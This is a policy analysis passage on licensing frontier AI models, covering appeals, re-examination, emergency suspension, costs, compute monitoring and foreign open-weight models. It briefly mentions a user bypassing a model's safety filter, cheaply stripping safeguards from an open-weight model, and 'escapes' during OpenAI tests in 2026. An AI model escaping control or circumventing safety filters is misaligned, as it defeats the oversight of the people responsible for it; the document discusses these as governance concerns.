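Self-selection is imperfect in ordinary courts too. About three-quarters of US appeals fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010), which proposes a cheap preliminary review to weed out weak cases. In its example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and correcting a mistake is worth $250,000. The court learns from the preliminary review whether the appeal has a 10% or a 90% chance of success. With these numbers, a losing party should give up if its chance of winning is below about 23%, go straight to a full appeal if it is above about 69%, and otherwise ask for the preliminary review. Shavell found no legal system that lets losing parties choose between a preliminary review and a full appeal.

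Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals, because an official who expects a higher body to overturn bad decisions has a reason to avoid making them. Shavell made this argument in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006).

### The mistakes that nobody appeals

Both benefits depend on the injured side being able to appeal. A developer will appeal a wrongful refusal, but it has no reason to appeal a wrongful approval, and the people the model endangers may not know it exists. The threat of appeal therefore pushes officials toward approval, because a reviewer who refuses may have to defend the decision before a higher body, while one who approves will have to do so only if there is an accident.

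In the screening example, five of the 100 applications are dangerous, and the first reviewer approves 90% of safe projects and 20% of dangerous ones. Here we assume that an equally accurate and independent body hears the appeals. The public advocate in the last two rows is an official who appeals 60% of wrongful approvals and 10% of rightful ones.

| Who appeals | Safe projects approved | Dangerous projects approved |
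|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85.5 | 1.0 |
| Only applicants with safe projects | 94.05 | 1.0 |
| Every refused applicant | 94.05 | 1.8 |
| Only the public advocate | 84.6 | 0.52 |
| Every refused applicant and the public advocate | 93.2 | 1.32 |

Shavell's sorting gives the result in the second row, which is the best for safe projects and does not reduce safety. If every refused applicant appeals, the system becomes what Sah and Stiglitz called a polyarchy, in which approval from either of two bodies is enough, and nearly twice as many dangerous projects get through as with no appeals. The advocate removes some of them, but fewer than the developers' appeals add. An advocate should therefore also argue against developers' appeals, so that someone is responsible for making the case for refusal to the appeals body.

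The advocate would need its own technical staff, full access to the file and a budget that the licensing authority doesn't control. It would also need protection from being judged by how many appeals it wins. Otherwise it might bring only the appeals it is sure to win and not challenge the doubtful approvals, which are the most worth testing.

Random audits don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. In the example, though, auditing a tenth of the first reviewer's approvals would stop only 0.08 dangerous projects and wrongly block almost 0.9 safe ones. Random audits are mainly useful for measuring how often a verifier makes mistakes. The central authority decides on only a few flagship models each year, so an outside team could audit all of them.

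A third possibility is to give other people standing, the legal right to bring a challenge. Under European banking law, only the person a decision addresses, or someone it concerns "directly and individually", can ask for an internal review. The EU's Court of Justice held that a bank's shareholders could not contest the loss of its licence, even though they stood to lose money. Under a test like that, hardly anyone could challenge the approval of a frontier model, because the risk is shared by the whole public. US nuclear law is more generous and lets people ask for a hearing if a licence may affect their interests, which is how Suffolk County could contest Shoreham's licence.

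Wide standing could let a competitor delay a rival's release. Shavell's preliminary review would help, because the appeals body could spend a few days deciding whether a challenger had serious evidence and drop the case if not. Outsiders will have little evidence before release because they can't use the model yet. Their right to bring a case will probably matter more afterwards, when researchers have found a problem and want the authority to reopen its approval.

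The authority's own reviewers have the best information before release, so their disagreement is a useful signal. Suppose three reviewers, each as accurate as before, decide by majority vote, and any approval with one dissent goes to a higher level for review. This rule would send up 92% of wrongful approvals and only 25% of rightful ones, which is far better than any other remedy considered here. The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently. They also have to feel free to dissent, which many of Boeing's authorised engineers did not.

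EMA's *Questions and answers* explains that disagreements between national agencies are escalated under EU medicines law whether they concern a medicine's first approval or a major change to it. A similar rule for AI would let one verifier contest another's approval of an adapted model.

### Re-examining opinions on medicines

A company that disagrees with an opinion from the European Medicines Agency's main committee has 15 days from receiving the opinion to request a re-examination, and 60 days from receiving it to submit detailed grounds. The committee then has 60 days to reach a final opinion, so the whole process can take 120 days. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) also lets the company request a re-examination when the agency proposes to suspend, change or revoke an existing approval.

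The same committee votes again, but it must appoint a new rapporteur, the member who leads the assessment, and replace any second member who helped lead the first one. According to EMA, under its rules the committee should make its best efforts to examine the case independently of its first opinion. It may consider only the points that the company disputes, and only data that existed when it gave its first opinion. A company with a new clinical trial has to apply again.

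The committee sometimes changes its mind. In January 2026 it backed Rezurock, a Sanofi drug for a complication of transplants that it had earlier rejected, after hearing from outside doctors who treat the disease (Slawther, *EMA Backs Sanofi's Rezurock After Initial Rejection On Advice From External Experts*, 2026). In June it recommended Daybu, a treatment for symptoms of Rett syndrome that it had also refused at first, but for a narrower use (Știrile ProTV, *Șase medicamente noi recomandate spre autorizare în UE. Ce boli tratează*, 2026). A re-examination can therefore end in a compromise that neither side proposed at the start. Two reversals are too few to show how often first opinions are wrong, and patients who think the committee approved something harmful have no equivalent procedure.

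These rules come from a 2004 regulation that the EU is about to replace. The European Parliament adopted the reform on 25 November 2026, and transitional provisions cover procedures already under way, according to *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The EU published the new laws on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December, but most apply only from December 2028, as Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports. The time for a first assessment will fall from 210 days to 180.

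The reform will also make approvals last indefinitely by default, and companies will have to renew them only if a safety concern arises, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation. Renewal forces an authority to re-examine a product even if nobody has complained. Without it, much more depends on the authority noticing new evidence and acting on it. That is tolerable for medicines, which have an established system for collecting reports of side effects, but approvals for frontier AI should expire because it has no system as mature.

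### A review that doesn't bind the bank supervisor

The European Central Bank (ECB) has outsiders review its decisions about banks but makes the final decision itself. Its Administrative Board of Review has five members with experience in finance, all from outside the ECB and the national supervisors. Under the *Decision of the European Central Bank of 14 April 2014* (2014), a bank has one month to request a review, and the board has two months to give an opinion. The Supervisory Board then drafts a new decision. It has 10 working days to do so if it is repeating the old decision and 20 if it is changing or cancelling it. The Governing Council adopts the final version, and the procedure usually ends about two months after the opinion.

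The opinion doesn't bind the ECB, which must consider it but may reject it. A bank that is still unhappy can go to the Court of Justice, and it can also skip the board and go there directly. The board issued 36 opinions in its first ten years, according to the ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*:

| What the board proposed | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Keep the decision | 17 |
| Amend it or give better reasons | 10 |
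| Cancel it, with or without a replacement | 2 |
| Nothing, because the request was inadmissible | 7 |

The board proposed some change in 12 of the 29 cases it examined fully. The figures don't show how often the ECB agreed. An opinion that the ECB can ignore may still matter in court, because judges can read it. One case concerned payments that national law imposed on banks for breaking limits on large loans. The board thought the ECB had to explain why the amount was proportionate, but the ECB treated the payment as automatic, and the EU's General Court annulled its decision.

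The charges are small but follow Shavell's logic. A company pays €5,000 if the decision stands, and can recover up to €50,000 of its costs if the ECB changes or cancels it, according to the ECB's *FAQs on the Administrative Board of Review*. The fee is too small to deter a bank with a weak case, yet the board has had only a few cases a year. Banks remain under the same supervisor after a review, which may discourage them more than the fee does, and AI developers would be in the same position.

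A non-binding opinion works well when the authority knows more than the reviewers, but it is a poor way to correct the authority's own wrongful approvals, because an authority that has publicly committed itself to a model can ignore the criticism. For frontier AI, the second team's opinion could bind the authority only when the team concludes that an approval is unsafe. The authority could still be stricter than the team advised, but it would have to ask the appeals body to overrule a finding that an approval was unsafe.

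### When the reviewer misses the deadline

The US drug law of 1938 followed the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken a liquid medicine containing a poison also used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the manufacturer had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but they could go ahead if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

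That default almost let thalidomide onto the US market. The application arrived in September 1960, and the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which reset the deadline each time, until the company withdrew it in March 1962. By then doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The law had worked because one official was stubborn.

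Later that year Congress gave the FDA more time and, more importantly, required companies to wait for explicit approval even if the FDA was late. A company tired of waiting can ask a court to order the agency to decide, but the court itself won't normally approve the drug.

When a verifier misses its deadline, whether approval or refusal is the better default depends on the likely harms and benefits of the projects. Suppose a verifier runs out of time on 20 ordinary applications, one of them dangerous. Approving them all is better than refusing them all unless the dangerous project does more than 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A missed deadline should therefore mean approval for the insurer's letter-writing model, provided that the insurer has submitted complete test results, and refusal for a flagship model.

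If the authority misses a deadline, the developer should be able to go to the appeals body the next day and get a fixed date for the decision. Otherwise, the authority could put off the decision indefinitely. The developer shouldn't get approval because of the delay, since a late review isn't evidence that the model is safe.

### What applies during a review

A contested ECB decision stays in force during the review, but the Governing Council can suspend it if the request for review has some merit and applying the decision at once might cause irreparable damage. The review board has proposed a suspension only once, in 2020, when it considered that the pandemic could justify one.

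A refusal should stay in force while the developer appeals. If a refused model stays off the market for three months, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. But if the developer could release the model during the appeal, even a correct refusal would fail to prevent the release. Reviewing the decision quickly is a better way to limit the delay than allowing a provisional release.

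It is harder to decide whether an approval should stay in force while it is being challenged. Customers may already rely on the model, and an automatic suspension would let any rival take it off the market by filing a complaint. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it, the approval should normally stay in force, but the appeals body should be able to suspend the part it is concerned about. If the approval allows the developer to publish the weights, the developer should have to wait until every challenge is over.

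### The flagship case, from refusal to final decision

Suppose the national authority lets the large developer train its flagship model and use it internally. The developer then asks to offer the model to the public through a chatbot and to publish the weights. On 1 March the authority refuses both requests because a classified test suggests the model could help a trained biologist make a virus spread more easily, although the verifier found nothing wrong in its own tests.

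The developer asks for a reconsideration because the authority tested a version without the final safeguards. The same team repeats the test on the right version. The model now refuses most but not all of the dangerous requests, and on 12 March the authority confirms its decision.

The developer next requests a re-examination. It must send its grounds within 15 days, and the reviewers must finish within another 30. These deadlines are shorter than those for European medicines, which would be too slow for a product that competitors may match in months. Two assessors who had no part in the refusal run their own tests before reading the first team's conclusions. They agree that the danger is real, but find that a filter on the developer's servers blocks nearly all of the dangerous answers. The filter would not restrict anyone running a private copy. On 22 April the authority follows their advice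 and allows the chatbot, with advanced biology available only to laboratories that the developer has checked. It still refuses to let the developer publish the weights.

Both sides now appeal. The developer wants to publish the weights, and the public advocate thinks even the chatbot is too dangerous. The appeals panel consists of judges and technical experts, all of whom can see classified material. While it considers the case, the refusal on the weights stands and the chatbot stays online, but the panel suspends access to the advanced biology for everyone. On 15 June, 106 days after the first refusal, the panel upholds the authority's decision and restores access for the checked laboratories. It adds the condition that the developer must report every successful attempt to get around the filter.

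### Evidence the developer can't see

The developer in this case has to respond to a test whose details are secret. Secrecy keeps dangerous questions away from criminals and stops developers from training a model to pass, but it also hides the test from the developer's staff, who are often the people best able to spot a bad design.

Bank supervision is of limited use as a model. A bank that asks the ECB's board for a review can see the ECB's file, except for confidential information, which may include internal documents and letters between supervisors. The ECB may still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement.

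Courts have dealt with harder cases in national security, where some of the evidence is secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. In some British cases a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the secret evidence and argues for the person it affects. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detainees must at least know enough about the allegations to give such a lawyer useful instructions.

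For the flagship model, the authority could tell the developer which ability worries it, how the model scored and what score it would accept, without revealing the questions. A cleared expert could examine the test on the developer's behalf. A lawyer alone wouldn't be enough, since the dispute is likely to be about whether the test measures what the authority thinks it does. The second team's tests also help, because a flaw in one set of questions matters less if another set, written independently, points to the same ability.

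### Suspending a model before the hearing

In September a user finds a way around the filter and posts it online. The authority can't wait for a hearing, because anyone can copy the method in the meantime. It needs to be able to suspend approval at once and justify the decision soon afterwards.

US aviation law has a workable procedure for reviewing emergency suspensions. The FAA can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the suspension pauses while the appeal continues. The board has 60 days to decide the full appeal.

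A panel can judge within days whether a danger is urgent and plausible, but establishing how serious it is takes more evidence and may require weeks of testing. The directive against Fable 5 had neither a quick review nor a full hearing, and the FRONTIER Act provides only the full hearing. An AI authority could use almost the same procedure as aviation, but its order should name the function the developer must switch off.

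In the invented case, the authority suspends the biology functions within hours, and the panel agrees three days later that the danger is urgent. The developer repairs the filter, the second team fails to defeat it, and the authority restores access after two weeks. The authority also reopens the original approval, because the assessors had relied on a filter that was weaker than they thought. If the developer later invents a much better safeguard, it should also be able to have the decision reopened and ask for wider access without starting again.

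### Why published weights can't be recalled

In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous medicine, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. The recall came too late for the people who had already taken it, but it kept anyone else from drinking what was seized. If the authority withdrew its approval after the flagship's weights had been public for a month, it could order websites to delete them, but people could still use their private copies.

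The expected harm is much larger if a model's weights are public than if the developer hosts it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals will find a use for the model that causes $100 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and the authority needs a month to notice and stop the abuse, the expected loss is $5 million. If the weights are public and defences take two years to catch up, the expected loss is $120 million.

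Permission to publish weights should therefore never be automatic when a deadline is missed, and it should always require a second team's agreement, even if no one requests a re-examination. The authority should also require a period of hosted use first, perhaps a year for a flagship model. In the invented case, the bypass was discovered about five months after the chatbot's release. If the panel had let the developer publish the weights in June, the authority would have learned in September about a danger it could no longer stop.

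## What would licensing cost, and could it be enforced?

Delay is the drawback that opponents of licensing mention most, and the best evidence on it comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. The typical review time fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues used sales data to value earlier access to new drugs, and estimated that the gain from faster reviews was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life, even if faster review was to blame for all of the withdrawn drugs.

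The deadlines may also have caused mistakes. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn or to need severe warnings. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the pattern may instead arise because difficult drugs keep reviewers busy until the deadline.

In nuclear power, the cost of licensing is harder to separate from the cost of building. A 2020 study of five decades of US plant costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared seven countries and found that costs had fallen in South Korea, which kept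 building similar designs, although critics have questioned the Korean figures. A license application can still be very expensive. NuScale, an American company, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its small reactor.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI, because a model loses value much faster than a drug or a reactor. If a drug has 12 years of steady sales before cheap copies arrive, a two-month delay costs its maker about 1.4% of those sales. If a model's revenue falls by 10% a month as competitors catch up, the same delay costs its developer 19% of the model's total revenue. The developer loses less if its competitors have to wait too, but its customers still go without the model during the delay.

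Developers would have to pay for tests as well as wait for approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that the main expense in drug regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Frontier developers already run many safety tests, so a licence would add only the cost of the tests they would otherwise skip. Vague standards add to the burden because developers can't prepare for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

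A fair comparison also needs to put a price on the disasters that a licence might prevent. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but without them officials would be comparing lost sales that companies can count with a danger that nobody has quantified.

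### Queues at the central authority

Tiers reduce delay in two ways. Routine applicants get a quick local decision, and the central authority has fewer cases ahead of each difficult one. The second effect can be surprisingly large. If applications arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time to a decision, in years:

average time = 1 ÷ (reviews the team can finish in a year − applications it receives in a year)

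In the screening example, the good trigger sent 9.4 of 100 applications to the central authority. The table assumes that 100 applications arrive each year and the central team can finish 12 reviews.

| Applications sent up each year | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months |
| 9.4 | 4.6 months |
| 11 | 12 months |
| 12 or more | The queue keeps growing |

Keeping up with all 86.5 locally approved applications a year would take a team more than seven times as large. The trigger sends the team only 9.4 a year, but if a few resignations cut its capacity from 12 reviews a year to 10, the average time per application would still rise from 4.6 months to 20.

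An authority therefore needs spare capacity. Holding up a flagship model for a month costs far more than paying extra reviewers through quiet periods. The harder problem is finding those reviewers. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise in frontier AI and recommend building it up urgently. Until then, they recommend that regulators set broad safety principles and closely supervise how companies meet them, because judging a company's practices takes less expertise than writing detailed rules.

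### Do licences protect large companies?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible for AI. A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing could burden developers with few resources, impede useful safety research and leave a handful of rich companies with more of the market. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, since OpenAI could absorb the costs more easily than a start-up. Altman's later opposition doesn't fit that explanation well, though a leading company may like a barrier to entry in principle and still dislike waiting for permission itself.

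Supporters of licensing usually reply that a high threshold spares small companies. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. If a licence adds $5 million in tests and paperwork, that is less than 4% of the computing cost, so a company that can afford the run can also afford the licence.

The reply gets weaker as the threshold falls. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so the same paperwork adds 36% to the cost. Each time the threshold is lowered to keep up with better training methods, licensing therefore extends to smaller companies. The authority could limit the harm to competition by charging fees in proportion to revenue, running the standard tests itself and giving academic safety researchers a simpler licensing process.

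### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Supporters of licensing like the FDA comparison because drug companies take the regulator seriously. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), these companies comply because they can't sell a drug without approval, whereas rich technology companies treat fines as a business expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it will soon need the regulator's goodwill again. The same incentive probably applies to AI developers, whose newest models are also their most valuable.

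Other conditions that make drug approval work are weaker or missing in AI:

- A drug is a particular molecule. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or combine it with another model, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product.
- Drug regulators mostly know what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone give them probabilities.
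- Regulators know about drug trials because companies must register them and hospitals take part. A developer can train and test a model on its own computers.
- An unapproved medicine is hard to sell widely, partly because insurers won't pay for it. Anyone can offer a model online.
- The companies that make, adapt and deploy an AI system may all be different, and its harms may spread to people who never used it.

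Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from milder rules and better tests before copying the FDA, though they don't conclude that approval is impossible. The weakness of that advice is that models improve faster than regulators gain experience. Requiring developers to notify the authority of large training runs would give it some experience before it had to make any decisions.

### Resilience instead of permission

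Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on restricting access to models or aligning every model. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. A resilient society repairs software quickly, detects new diseases early and can keep its hospitals running during a cyberattack. They also argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will, which would leave time to adapt.

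Unlike a licence, resilience works against a model that nobody declared, and it also helps against dangers unrelated to AI. But some defences take years to build, and others are much slower than the attack. A vaccine that takes six months to develop can't save people who die before it is ready. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A licence that delays a dangerous release is much more useful if someone uses the delay to prepare, which is the aim of the voluntary US early-access scheme.

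### Free speech, code and weights

An American developer that was denied a licence could argue that the government was censoring it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. Courts in California agreed that his source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, but the case ended without setting a binding precedent.

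Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the same reasoning would probably protect the code that trains a model, but not its weights. Engineers read, teach and discuss training code. The weights are instructions to a machine, and people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that models have strong protection.

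The government then needs a stronger or weaker justification depending on the rule. A rule that applies regardless of a model's output, such as a requirement to guard the weights against theft, must substantially serve an important public interest. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test governments rarely meet. Mark and Scher think the government could meet it here. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a non-profit from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States.

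Courts also expect a licensing system that affects speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and to make the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation can meet these conditions and would probably survive a court challenge. But the law would need careful drafting. Secret tests make the standards less clear, and automatically refusing a flagship model when the authority misses its deadline hardly counts as a prompt decision. Most proposals also require the developer to prove that its model is safe, whereas a court might require the authority to prove that the model is dangerous. The law could let developers submit the evidence first and then make the authority defend any refusal before a judge.

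Restrictions on research are much harder to defend. To stop a scientist from publishing a new training method it had classified, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that AI can do damage than anything available in 2025, but the damage was not irreparable.

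### What agencies can do without a new law

Congress has not clearly given any agency the power to license frontier models. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher don't think older statutes would provide the missing authority. The Defense Production Act, for example, helps the President secure supplies for national defence, so it is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

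Even with a new law, writing the rules takes time. For a major federal rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment 60 days or more, and a final review another 90 days. That adds up to at least eight months, not counting drafting. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of those eight months would need less than a third of that by the end. Congress could shorten the process for threshold changes or exempt them from some of these steps.

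The Commerce Department is already testing the limits of its powers. On 19 November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule on renting advanced chips to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to say its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed one.

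### How an unlicensed run could be noticed

The rule is one example of how a government can find out who is using chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count together towards that amount. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed used earlier, that many chips would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

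National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, before the rule came, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips seemed free to rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia, where new data centres met the demand. An AI developer that was refused a licence at home could also rent chips abroad.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips. The billing records that cloud companies already keep are the easiest to use, and they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a customer's total would stand out well before the run ended. However, the records don't cover a developer's own data centre, and a customer can divide a run between several providers. Licensing large computing facilities would cover private data centres,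 and a shared register of chip-hours would expose divided runs if providers also checked who owned each customer.

Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its use of power, networks and memory. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time. If it made errors at that rate in both directions, then among 1,000 large computing jobs that included 20 undeclared training runs, it would flag 19 of those runs and 49 other jobs. Inspectors could check all 68. But nobody has systematically tested such software on developers who disguise their training.

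Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 20,000-chip run in the earlier example draws 28 megawatts for 87 days, about as much as 23,000 American homes. Infrared images can reveal the heat, but not whether the computers are training a model or simulating the climate. The start-up's run on 250 chips would also be much harder to spot, because it would use only about as much power as 300 homes. As efficiency improves, more of the runs that matter will be small enough to escape notice.

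A meter on each chip would be more precise. Some chips already count operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they won't help much before the early 2030s.

Employees can report things that machines can't detect, such as a false description of a model's purpose. If 50 people know about an illegal run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance is lower if they share loyalties or fears, so legal protection and rewards matter. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that the new Congress could pass protection for AI whistleblowers with enough votes to override a veto, and expects both parties to support action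 against chip smuggling.

### Capable models from abroad

None of this stops an American from downloading a model that a foreign company trained. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found in a November report that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are already widely used in the American economy. The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Much of the use is hard to trace because a company can adapt and rename such a model and build it into another product.

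Price explains much of the demand for Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure covers only OpenRouter's customers, who are probably more willing than most to switch models, and it excludes companies that run models on their own computers.

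The safety problem is clearest in hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. According to the House report, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited a longer lag, with Chinese models trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

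An American authority that refuses to let a developer publish a model's weights may therefore delay criminals by only five to seven months. That is still enough time to repair many software flaws, though not to replace old equipment in every hospital. Federal investigations found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. A licence could lengthen the delay by requiring developers to check their customers and block such collection.

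A national licence is more useful against dangers that begin inside American companies. It could have required OpenAI to stop its tests after the first escapes in 2026, regardless of what Zhipu was publishing. It is much less useful against criminals who already have a comparable model. It could also make matters worse if its costs pushed more American companies towards foreign models that no American authority had reviewed.

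The House report recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren finds the report's account of the security risks vague and prefers its proposal to support competitive American open-weight models. A ban would protect those systems from hidden flaws in the models, but would not stop a criminal from using the same models to attack the systems. A rule based on origin could also exclude a harmless Chinese model while admitting a dangerous one from elsewhere.

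A licensing authority could instead test every leading open-weight model as soon as it appears, wherever it comes from, and warn hospitals, banks and software companies about what it can do. It could also require American cloud companies to get approval before offering the most dangerous models, though it could not control private copies. International certification could address the source of the problem only if China took part. Until then, an American authority should expect its refusals to be effective for only months, and decide in advance who will use that time to prepare.
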